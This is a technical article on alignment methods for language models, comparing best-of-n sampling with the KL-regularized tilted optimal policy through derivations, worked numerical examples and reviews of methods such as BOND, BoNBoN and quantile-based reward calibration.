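# Best-of-n sampling as an approximation to the KL-regularized optimal policy

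## The two policies and why they are compared

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. KL-regularized reinforcement learning pursues the same goal through training. It adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The policy that maximizes this training objective has an exact formula, but no language model can sample from it directly. Best-of-n is simple to implement and does not use this objective. If the distribution of its answers is still close to that of the optimal policy, a developer can skip the training.

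### Policies, rewards and divergence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, appends it and repeats until it reaches an end marker. The probability of the whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over answers is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref(y|x), is the policy before any selection or further training.

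The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores an answer y to a prompt x. It usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. It can also be a simple measure, such as the length of the answer.

Maximizing only the expected reward gives a poor language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

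The usual remedy is to penalize distance from π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two policies agree. It is not symmetric, and here the average runs over answers from the new policy. For example, a policy that produces only the best 1% of what π_ref would write, in the same relative proportions as before, has a divergence from π_ref of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the new policy keeps most of the reference model's abilities.

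### The tilted policy

Putting reward and penalty together gives the KL-regularized objective, which a policy π should make as large as possible for each prompt:

J(π) = E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_ref).

The parameter β > 0 is the inverse temperature. A large β penalizes divergence weakly, and a small β penalizes it strongly. Notation varies, which causes confusion. Korbak et al. and Beirami et al. use β for the penalty coefficient, which is 1/β in the formula above.

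The optimum follows from a short calculation. Define the tilted policy

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where the normalizing constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(β r(x, y)) over all answers y. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r = (1/β)·(log π_β − log π_ref + log Z).

Now insert this expression for r into J(π). The penalty contributes −(1/β)·E[log π − log π_ref], the two log π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

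J(π) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β. So the tilted policy π_β is the unique optimum, and any other policy π falls short of the optimal value by exactly KL(π‖π_β)/β. This gap formula applies to best-of-n as well as to a trained model.

Under the formula, the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(β times their difference in reward). As β goes to zero, the tilted policy approaches π_ref, and as β grows, it concentrates on the highest-reward answers. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. They view training with a KL penalty as variational inference, a search for the network that best approximates this posterior, and methods that work on the model's output without changing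 its weights as sampling from the posterior. Best-of-n belongs, at least loosely, with these sampling methods.

This form of the objective is in current use. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) builds its theory on it and assumes that training reaches π_β exactly, which the paper calls a simplification.

Some authors maximize E[r] subject to a budget, KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ, instead of using a penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution is again a tilted policy, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ. A policy with no more divergence than π_β and a higher expected reward would also score higher on J, which contradicts the optimality of π_β. So π_β is optimal for a budget equal to its own divergence. That divergence rises continuously from zero as β increases (its derivative is β times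 the variance of the reward under π_β), so every budget has a matching β, up to the divergence at which all the probability is on the top-scoring answers.

The two forms therefore give the same family of policies, though setting a separate budget for each prompt leads to a different β for each. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a single budget averaged over prompts, which leads to one β for all of them.

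### Why nobody samples from it directly

The difficulty is computing Z, which sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Sampling from π_β token by token does not avoid the problem. It requires multiplying each next-token probability under π_ref by the average of exp(β r) over all the ways π_ref might finish the answer from that point, and a reward model that scores only finished answers does not provide this average.

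Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, analyze a simplified model in which repeated matrix multiplication yields Z, because each token depends only on a short stretch of preceding text and the reward adds up over neighbouring positions. A learned reward that scores an answer as a whole lacks this structure. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network to estimate the expected reward of an unfinished answer and use its estimates to tilt each token's probability. This solves a token-level version of the problem, which they describe as more restrictive than the version for whole answers, so the result is not π_β either.

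The standard way to approximate π_β is to train a model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the early work, repeatedly samples answers from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model approximates π_β, but how closely is unknown. The network may be unable to represent π_β, or the run may stop early or use poor settings. Much of the confusion about best-of-n comes from treating a PPO-trained model as the optimal policy.

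### The best-of-n procedure

Best-of-n avoids both the sum and the training:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt independently from π_ref.
2. Score each answer with the reward r.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

The best-of-n policy is the distribution of the answer from step 3. With n = 1, it is π_ref. Larger values of n raise the expected reward and move the policy further from π_ref, so n controls this trade-off roughly as β does for the tilted policy, but only in whole-number steps. Older papers also call the method rejection sampling or reranking, and some write N or K for n.

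Balasundaram and Rameshwar stress that best-of-n sampling requires only samples from the model, whereas the tilted policy requires the model's probabilities. However, best-of-n sampling has to generate and score n answers for every prompt. Mudgal and colleagues note that the user sees nothing until all n answers are complete, which is inconvenient when the task is a long essay.

### A puzzle from 2021 to 2023

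Given how crude the procedure is, one would expect a trained policy to beat it. Several early experiments found otherwise.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Their baseline was trained to imitate human demonstrations. Human judges preferred the baseline's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model to the baseline's ordinary answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. The methods were not compared at equal KL divergence, and Nakano and colleagues suggested that best-of-64 did better because it uses far more computation per question, can visit many more websites and choose with hindsight, and has no training settings to tune.

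In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted reward against KL(π‖π_ref) for both methods. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Both methods then optimized a proxy. PPO was "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n, meaning it needed much more divergence to reach a given reward. Mudgal and colleagues saw the same ordering with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, when the reward was the logarithm of the answer's length. That test is cleaner because the length reward is the actual objective, not a proxy for it.

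Yang and colleagues explain why this was puzzling. On a plot of expected reward against divergence, the tilted policy is by definition the upper limit, because no policy with the same divergence has a higher expected value of the reward that defines it. Best-of-n came closer to that limit than PPO did, even though only PPO optimizes for it.

Part of the answer is that the PPO curves do not describe π_β. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of their reinforcement learning experiments, so most of the runs were not aimed at a tilted policy. With the penalty on, the proxy reward at a given divergence went up, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward did not measurably improve. They also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without increasing reward. This can happen in training but not with best-of-n or the tilted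 policy, which shift the odds between two answers only when their rewards differ.

The horizontal axis, KL divergence, also has problems. Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, with PPO reaching the higher peak. For best-of-n, both they and Mudgal and colleagues calculated the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues later proved that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence is at most log 2 (about 0.69 nats) for any n. Overestimating the divergence places best-of-n too far to the right and makes it look worse, so this error cannot explain its lead.

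The experiments used GPT-3 and PaLM 2 models with the PPO recipes of their day, so they don't indicate how best-of-n would compare with a policy that a leading laboratory trains in 2026. The theoretical question behind them, which concerns π_β rather than PPO, still matters.

In a recent experiment, Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the tilted policy itself rather than with a trained policy. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and approximated the tilted policy by reweighting those answers in proportion to exp(β r). They then measured how the best achievable gold reward grows with the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. A single formula fitted best-of-n and tilting almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.1% of the variance with the smallest proxy model and 97.2% and 97.0% with the largest. This gives some support for substituting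 one for the other, but the agreement is only about a trend in average reward, and two policies can share that trend while giving quite different probabilities to individual answers.

Best-of-n and the tilted policy π_β are different distributions, as a small example shows. Take three equally likely answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the probability triples from the first answer to the second but grows by a factor of only 5/3 from the second to the third. A tilted policy multiplies the probability by exp(β) at both steps, so no choice of β reproduces best-of-2, although some come near it. Yang and colleagues, and later Balasundaram and Rameshwar, proved that the two policies become equivalent for very long answers under certain assumptions, but "equivalent" in those theorems has a weaker, technical meaning. For a real model and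 a practical n, is best-of-n close to π_β, and if so, is it close as a distribution over answers or only in the reward it earns for a given divergence?

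## Writing best-of-n as a tilted policy

We have a formula for the tilted policy, and to compare it directly with best-of-n we need the probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. Calculating this probability also shows that best-of-n solves a KL-regularized problem, though with a different reward from the one used to rank the answers.

### The density

The derivation replaces rewards with ranks. For an answer y, the reward quantile u(y) is the probability that a fresh draw from π_ref scores no higher than y. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write for that prompt. Suppose for now that ties have probability zero, which also means the model never writes the same answer twice. The quantile of a random draw from π_ref is then uniform between 0 and 1, since 30% of draws fall in the bottom 30%, and likewise for any other percentage.

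1. The answer with the highest reward also has the highest quantile, so the quantile of the best-of-n answer is the maximum of n independent uniform numbers.
2. This maximum is at most t only if all n numbers are at most t, which happens with probability t^n.
3. The derivative of t^n is n·t^(n−1), while a single uniform draw has density 1. Best-of-n therefore returns answers at quantile u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as often as π_ref does.

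Without ties, the quantile identifies the answer, so

π_bon(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·n·u(y)^(n−1).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) bases its analysis on this density. Best-of-n weights each answer by the factor n·u^(n−1). With n = 16, this factor exceeds 1 only for u above about 0.83, so the top 17% of answers become more likely and the rest become less likely.

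### Exact probabilities when answers can repeat

A real language model chooses among separate answers, each with its own positive probability, and it can write the same one twice. Beirami and colleagues give the exact formula for this case. It uses two numbers for each answer: F(y), the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y (the quantile u again), and F⁻(y), the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same reward,

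π_bon(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower. Their difference is the probability that y is the best answer drawn.

Their proof can be pictured by arranging the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, with each answer taking up a segment as long as its probability. The segment for y runs from F⁻(y) to F(y). Sampling an answer means picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost. The exact weight of y is the average of n·v^(n−1) as v runs over its segment. This average lies between n·(F⁻)^(n−1) and n·F^(n−1). If the top answer has a probability of one in a million and n is 100, these two limits differ by about 0.01%.

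The continuous formula fails when single answers are likely. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin, where one side has reward 0 and the other has reward 1. For the worse side, F = 1/2 and F⁻ = 0, so best-of-n returns it with probability 2^(−n), the chance that all n tosses land on that side. Best-of-n returns the better side with probability 1 − 2^(−n). The continuous formula would instead give the better side a probability of n/2, which is more than 1 for any n above 2.

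Graders that only mark answers right or wrong are a practical version of the coin example. Many answers then share the same reward, and F^n − (F⁻)^n is the probability that best-of-n picks any answer from the tied group. Random tie-breaking divides that probability among the tied answers in proportion to π_ref. If a model is right 20% of the time, best-of-16 is right 97% of the time, and each correct answer's weight relative to π_ref is about 4.9 instead of 16.

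How well the continuous formula fits depends on the task. Gui and colleagues consider it a mild simplification because a prompt has a vast number of possible answers. This is reasonable for long free-form text with a finely graded reward, but less so for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B IT on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the KL formula derived from the continuous density was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20.

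### The reward for which best-of-n is optimal

Both policies have the form π_ref × (an increasing function of the reward). The function is exp(β r)/Z for the tilted policy and n·u^(n−1) for best-of-n without ties. Gui and colleagues place most alignment methods in this class and allow the function to vary by prompt. It varies for best-of-n because a score of 2 may be exceptional for a hard prompt and ordinary for an easy one.

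The last step is to write the power as an exponential:

u^(n−1) = exp((n−1)·log u).

Best-of-n is therefore exactly the tilted policy for the log-quantile reward log u, with β = n − 1 and Z = 1/n. This makes it the optimal policy for KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/(n−1) when the reward is log u instead of r.

The existence of some such reward is trivial. Any policy π that can produce the same answers as π_ref is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward log(π/π_ref). The informative part is that log u does not depend on n. One reward serves for every n, and n only sets how strongly the policy pursues it. This separation is exact only without ties. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the reward for the general case, which has a second term:

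log F + (1/(n−1))·log[1 + F⁻/F + (F⁻/F)² + … + (F⁻/F)^(n−1)].

The second term does depend on n and lies between 0 and (log n)/(n−1). Without ties, it equals the upper limit for every answer, so it has no effect on the policy.

The table shows the log-quantile reward and the resulting weights, assuming no ties.

| Reward quantile u | Log-quantile reward | Weight, n = 4 | Weight, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
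| 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.004 | 1.6 × 10^−14 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises the reward by 1.61, but going from there to the very top adds only 0.69. Sessa and colleagues observe that this pushes a policy to avoid bad answers more than to seek the very best ones. Even with n = 100, the best possible answer is upweighted only 2.7 times as much as one at the 99th percentile. The reward depends only on how r ranks the answers, so any order-preserving rescaling of r leaves best-of-n unchanged.

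Averaging the logarithm of the weight over the answers that best-of-n returns gives log n − (n−1)/n, the KL formula from the early experiments. The formula is exact when there are no ties and an upper bound otherwise.

### Training a model to match best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, reach the same result from the other direction. They ask which training objective has best-of-n as its optimum, and they choose KL(π‖π_bon), averaged over answers from the policy in training. Inserting the density without ties gives

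KL(π‖π_bon) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (n−1)·E[log u] − log n.

The last term is a constant. Minimizing the divergence from best-of-n is therefore the same as maximizing

(n−1)·E[log u] − KL(π‖π_ref),

which is the usual objective J(π) with log u as the reward, multiplied by n − 1. When answers can repeat, Amini and colleagues replace u with F⁻ and prove that the expression is then a lower bound on −KL(π‖π_bon). In their experiments, models that they trained on the bound performed about as well as models trained on the exact objective.

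Training this way requires an estimate of log u for each answer. Amini and colleagues draw M other answers to the same prompt from π_ref and count how many score lower. They tested this on 5,000 prompts, and for every prompt the reward distribution estimated from 250 draws was statistically indistinguishable from the one estimated from 600. The number of draws does not have to grow with n, because n enters the objective only as a coefficient. For the same reason, n does not have to be a whole number, and their settings for the bound correspond to values of n from 1.2 to 201.

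They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews, with a classifier's probability of positive sentiment as the reward. Actual best-of-n sampling gave the best results. Among the trained models, the variational method produced half of the points on the Pareto front, meaning the runs that no other run beat on both performance and KL divergence. PPO with the ordinary reward produced 4% of the front when performance meant the win rate against π_ref, and 33% when it meant average reward. This difference is expected, because a win rate depends on ranks and PPO was maximizing the average reward.

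Gui and colleagues train on the best and the worst of n answers to each prompt. The best-of-n density determines how much the log-odds of the best answer over the worst should rise on average, which is (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 18 nats for n = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, therefore has a training target with nothing to tune. In their tests on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reached higher win rates for a given divergence than standard preference-training methods. Amini and colleagues found it much less competitive, with 4% and 7% of the two Pareto fronts. An average change in log-odds does not determine most of the distribution's shape, so a model can meet the target without reproducing best-of-n.

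BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, is the version that went into released models. Distillation means training a model to produce in one draw what a costlier procedure would produce. Sessa and colleagues combine two training signals:

- They fine-tune the model on answers that best-of-n selected. This reduces KL(π_bon‖π), which is large when the model misses answers that best-of-n would give.
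- They run reinforcement learning with an estimate of log u as the reward and a KL penalty of 1/(n−1). This reduces KL(π‖π_bon), which is large when the model writes answers that best-of-n would almost never return.

In a summarization test with n = 4, 8 and 16, an equal mixture of the two reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning alone left the model with lower log-quantiles. The researchers dropped the correction term for repeated answers after finding it made no significant difference.

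Best-of-n is hard to distil in one step when n is large, because raising u to the power n − 1 magnifies any error in the estimate of u. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating the procedure with a small n. An answer at quantile u under π_ref is at quantile u^n among best-of-n answers. Taking the best of k of those multiplies the weight n·u^(n−1) by k·(u^n)^(k−1), which gives nk·u^(nk−1). This is the weight for best-of-nk, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

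The practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses best-of-2 throughout and compares each new answer with two draws from a slowly updated copy of the model. The reward is −log 16 if the new answer scores below both draws and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = −log 2, exactly its log-quantile. The match is rougher elsewhere. At the first percentile, the expected reward is −2.7, while the log-quantile is −4.6. Because of these shortcuts, the result is not exactly best-of-n for any n. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to fine-tune several models, including the Gemma 1.1 models.

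On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher average rewards at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did with the ordinary reward r at any of four penalty strengths. Since no policy has a higher average reward at a given KL divergence than the tilted policy for r, the REINFORCE runs must have fallen short of that policy. The result is evidence that the log-quantile objective, log u, was easier to optimize in practice.

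### How much each policy can raise an answer's probability

The weight n·u^(n−1) is never more than n. This bound also holds when answers can repeat, because best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's probability under π_ref. The same argument applies to any set of answers. If the reference model produces a dangerous answer with probability one in a million, best-of-100 returns one with probability at most 1 in 10,000, whatever reward model is used.

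The tilted weight exp(β r)/Z has no comparable limit. Suppose one answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, while all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 1, exp(20) is about 485 million and Z is about 486, so the weight of the rare answer is nearly a million. The tilted policy returns it 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.01% for best-of-100. Best-of-n would need about 6.2 million draws to return it as often as the tilted policy does.

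If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilted weight is at most exp(βR). This bound grows exponentially with β and depends on the scale of the reward, while the bound for best-of-n depends only on the number of draws.

With unbounded rewards, the tilted policy may not exist. Z is the average of exp(β r) over draws from π_ref, which is infinite if high rewards are not rare enough. For example, suppose the share of answers with a reward above t is exp(−t) for t ≥ 0. Then Z = 1/(1−β) for β below 1, and it is infinite from β = 1 onwards. If the share falls off only as 1/t², Z is infinite for every positive β. When Z is infinite, the objective J has no maximum. Best-of-n is still well defined, because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

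A real model has a maximum answer length, so Z is a sum over finitely many answers and is finite, but a few rare answers can still dominate it. In the example with one high-reward answer in a million, 1,000 draws from π_ref would almost certainly miss that answer, and the estimate of Z would be 1 instead of 486.

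## What happens when the reward is rescaled

The scale of a reward model's scores is partly a convention. A developer can double the scores, take their exponential or squeeze them between 0 and 1 without changing how the answers rank. None of these changes affects best-of-n, but most of them change the tilted policy. Whether this is a strength or a weakness of best-of-n depends on whether the size of a reward carries information beyond the ranking.

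### Best-of-n depends only on the order

Let g be a strictly increasing function, possibly a different one for each prompt, and replace the reward r with r′ = g(r). The best-of-n policy stays the same for every n:

1. Since g is strictly increasing, y₁ scores higher than y₂ under r′ exactly when it does under r, and two answers tie under r′ exactly when they tie under r.
2. For any n draws from π_ref, the same answers therefore share the top score under both rewards.
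3. Random tie-breaking chooses among these answers with the same probabilities, so both versions return each answer equally often for that set of draws.
4. The draws themselves do not depend on the reward. Averaging over them gives the same distribution.

The argument treats each prompt separately, so g can vary between prompts. It holds even if the rewards are not continuous, as long as g is strictly increasing. Rounding or capping the rewards creates new ties, and best-of-n then chooses at random between answers that it used to distinguish.

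Amini and colleagues expect this invariance to make training on log u less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the reward, a well-known problem in reinforcement learning.

### The tilted policy depends on reward differences

Suppose that r with inverse temperature β and r′ with inverse temperature β′ give the same tilted policy. Setting the two formulas equal and taking logarithms gives

r′ = (β/β′)·r + (log Z′ − log Z)/β′.

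The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so r′ must have the form a·r + b(x), with a > 0. Conversely, any reward of this form gives the original policy if β is divided by a. The division undoes the scaling, and b(x) cancels because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. After any other transformation, no choice of β recovers the original policy.

If the developer uses one β for all prompts, the multiplier a must also be the same for all of them, though b can vary between prompts. If a grader only marks answers right or wrong, there are only two reward values per prompt, so every increasing transformation has the form a·r + b and changes only the strength of the tilt.

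In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtracted a reference score from the reward for each prompt, without any further transformation. This did not change the results of reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a toy model with three possible answers, A, B and C. Their probabilities under π_ref are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820.

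The exact formula F^n − (F⁻)^n gives the best-of-4 probabilities: 0.75⁴ = 0.316 for A, 0.95⁴ − 0.75⁴ = 0.498 for B and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 for C. The KL divergence of best-of-4 from π_ref is

0.316·log(0.316/0.75) + 0.498·log(0.498/0.20) + 0.185·log(0.185/0.05) ≈ 0.425 nats.

The tilted policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-4 when β = 2.976. Its weights before normalization are 0.787, 0.326 and 0.574, which give probabilities of 0.466, 0.193 and 0.340. At matched KL, best-of-4 returns B more than twice as often as the tilted policy, and C about half as often. The tilted policy makes B slightly rarer than it was under π_ref. B's reward is close to A's and far below C's, so raising C's probability lowers both A's and B's.

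Now change the rewards to 0, 0.5 and 1. The order is the same, so best-of-4 does not move.

| Policy | Rewards 0.016, 0.164, 0.820 | Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.316, 0.498, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.498, 0.185 |
| Tilted, β = 2.976 | 0.466, 0.193, 0.340 | 0.287, 0.339, 0.375 |
| Tilted, divergence 0.425 | 0.466, 0.193, 0.340 | 0.372, 0.339, 0.289 |

With β unchanged, the divergence of the tilted policy rises from 0.425 to 0.657 nats. Lowering β to 2.455 brings the divergence back down but does not restore the old policy, because B's reward now lies halfway from A's to C's instead of 18% of the way, and changing β does not alter that proportion.

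Capping the original rewards at 0.164 does change best-of-4, because B and C now tie. It returns them with probabilities 0.547 and 0.137.

### One β, two prompts

Rewards can also be on different scales for different prompts. Suppose the rewards of π_ref's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one prompt, and between 0 and 5 on another. An answer at quantile u then has reward u on the first prompt and 5u on the second. With β = 2, the tilted policy weights answers by exp(2u) on the first prompt and exp(10u) on the second.

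| | Tilted, narrow prompt | Tilted, wide prompt | Best-of-4, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from π_ref | 0.15 nats | 1.30 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Chance of an answer in the top 10% | 21% | 63% | 34% |
| Win rate against π_ref | 66% | 90% | 80% |

The win rate is the probability that the policy's answer scores higher than a fresh draw from π_ref. Best-of-4 uses the weight 4u³ on both prompts.

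If a reward of 5 is five times as valuable as a reward of 1, the unequal treatment is correct. The tilted policy's average reward over the two prompts is 2.58, compared with 2.46 if the same total divergence were split equally between them. But if the wider spread is an accident of how the reward model learned, there is no good reason for the policy to move far on one prompt and hardly at all on the other.

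Real reward models vary in this way. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness. The relation between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 differed considerably from prompt to prompt. This result does not show which of the differences reflect real differences in quality.

### Do the magnitudes mean anything?

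Gui and colleagues argue that answers should be judged by rank when the reward comes from pairwise preferences. In their setup, an annotator prefers one answer to another exactly when its reward is higher. The annotator's choices then determine the reward only up to an increasing transformation, so average reward is not a safe basis for comparing policies. In the three-answer example, a policy that always returns B averages 0.164, and one that returns A or C with equal probability averages 0.418. Changing the rewards to 0, 0.9 and 1 preserves every preference, but the first policy then averages 0.9 and the second 0.5.

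They therefore judge a policy by its win rate against π_ref. The win rate is the average of u, so a tilted policy with u as its reward has the highest win rate for a given divergence. They concede that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, because small and large wins should then count differently. They leave open whether an explicit reward scale ever gives a demonstrable advantage.

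Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that annotators are noisy and prefer y₁ to y₀ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Under this assumption, how often annotators prefer one answer to another determines the difference in reward between them. A 90% preference means a reward gap of 2.2, and a 99% preference means a gap of 4.6. As Wang and colleagues point out, the data then determine the rewards up to an additive constant for each prompt, which does not affect the tilted policy. So preferences fix the magnitudes that the tilted policy needs if the Bradley–Terry model is right, though Gui and colleagues say that it is not obvious when it is.

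Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, also doubt that learned reward magnitudes are meaningful, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that we should collect better information about magnitudes. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, or one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same large reward gap. Most datasets also compare any two answers only once, so they can't show how often people prefer one to the other.

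No training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model. For example, two models might differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so the method would select the same model for both developers, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

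If a developer has consistent preferences between whole models, those preferences determine the rewards up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and one additive constant for each prompt. These are exactly the changes to the rewards that leave the family of tilted policies unchanged.

To measure magnitudes, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than asking which answer was better. They then compared training on these amounts with DPO, a common method that trains directly on preference pairs:

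- In a small test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge the models as wholes. Training on amounts favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO.
- In a full training run, the two methods favored the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison counted in proportion to the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%.
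- On differences of style, DPO did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

This is reasonable evidence that people can report magnitudes and that training can use them. The amounts were hypothetical, though, since no annotator paid.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that any evaluation grounded only in preference data must be a form of win rate, which they define broadly as the average of h(p). Here p is the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's answer to an opponent's, and h can be any strictly increasing function. If h(p) = p, the result is the ordinary win rate. If h(p) = log(p/(1−p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the average reward minus a constant. The theorem allows both measures, so it does not support Gui and colleagues in favoring the ordinary win rate over average reward. Zhang and Ranganath also show that, under the Bradley–Terry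 model and without a KL penalty, every h has the same optimal policy. The choice of h matters once a penalty keeps the policy from returning only the best answer.

The impossibility proof concerns trade-offs between prompts, such as a medical question and a spelling correction. Best-of-n makes no such trade-offs when it picks an answer, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Reward magnitudes would still help a developer decide which prompts deserve a larger n. They also matter for the claim that best-of-n approximates the optimal policy π_β, because π_β depends on the magnitudes of r, while best-of-n uses only the ranking. Someone who trusts only the ranking can still defend best-of-n as a way to select highly ranked answers, but has no particular π_β for it to approximate.

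### Transforming the reward before tilting

A developer who distrusts the reward's raw scale but wants to keep KL-regularized training can transform the reward before training. Each transformation defines a new optimal policy.

| Reward used for the tilt | Weight before normalization | What changes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| r | exp(β r) | Differences in raw reward |
| u | exp(β u) | Ranks only |
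| log u | u^β | Ranks only, with a heavy penalty on bad answers |
| log σ(r − r_good) | σ(r − r_good)^β | Differences in reward, mostly below the threshold r_good |

The second row is what Balashankar and colleagues call calibration. Like Amini and colleagues, they estimate quantiles from other answers that π_ref gives to the same prompt, but they count ties as half. They used 100 answers per prompt, so all the estimates for a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. Without ties, u has the same distribution on every prompt, so a given β has the same effect on all of them. In their tests, calibration gave higher win rates at a given divergence than several existing methods on two dialogue tasks, and about the same win rates on summarization.

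Calibration removes most of the disagreement in the three-answer example. With ties counted as half, the calibrated rewards are 0.375, 0.85 and 0.975 for both sets of raw rewards. At a divergence of 0.425 nats, the new tilted policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.318, 0.488 and 0.193, compared with 0.316, 0.498 and 0.185 for best-of-4.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same transformation, but to make the normalizing constant Z easy to compute. With u as the reward and no ties, Z = (exp(β) − 1)/β for every prompt, so a model can learn directly from individual scored answers instead of from pairs. They calculate that estimating Z from raw rewards would take about 10^40 samples if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 10. In a coding test, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average pass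 rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%.

Matrenok and colleagues describe their target as an approximation to best-of-n with n = β + 1. The quantile tilt and best-of-n give good answers nearly the same weight because log u is close to u − 1 when u is near 1. For n = 16 and β = 15, the two weights are almost equal at the 90th percentile. At the median, the quantile tilt's weight is about 17 times the best-of-n weight, so the approximation is poor for mediocre answers, though both policies rarely return them.

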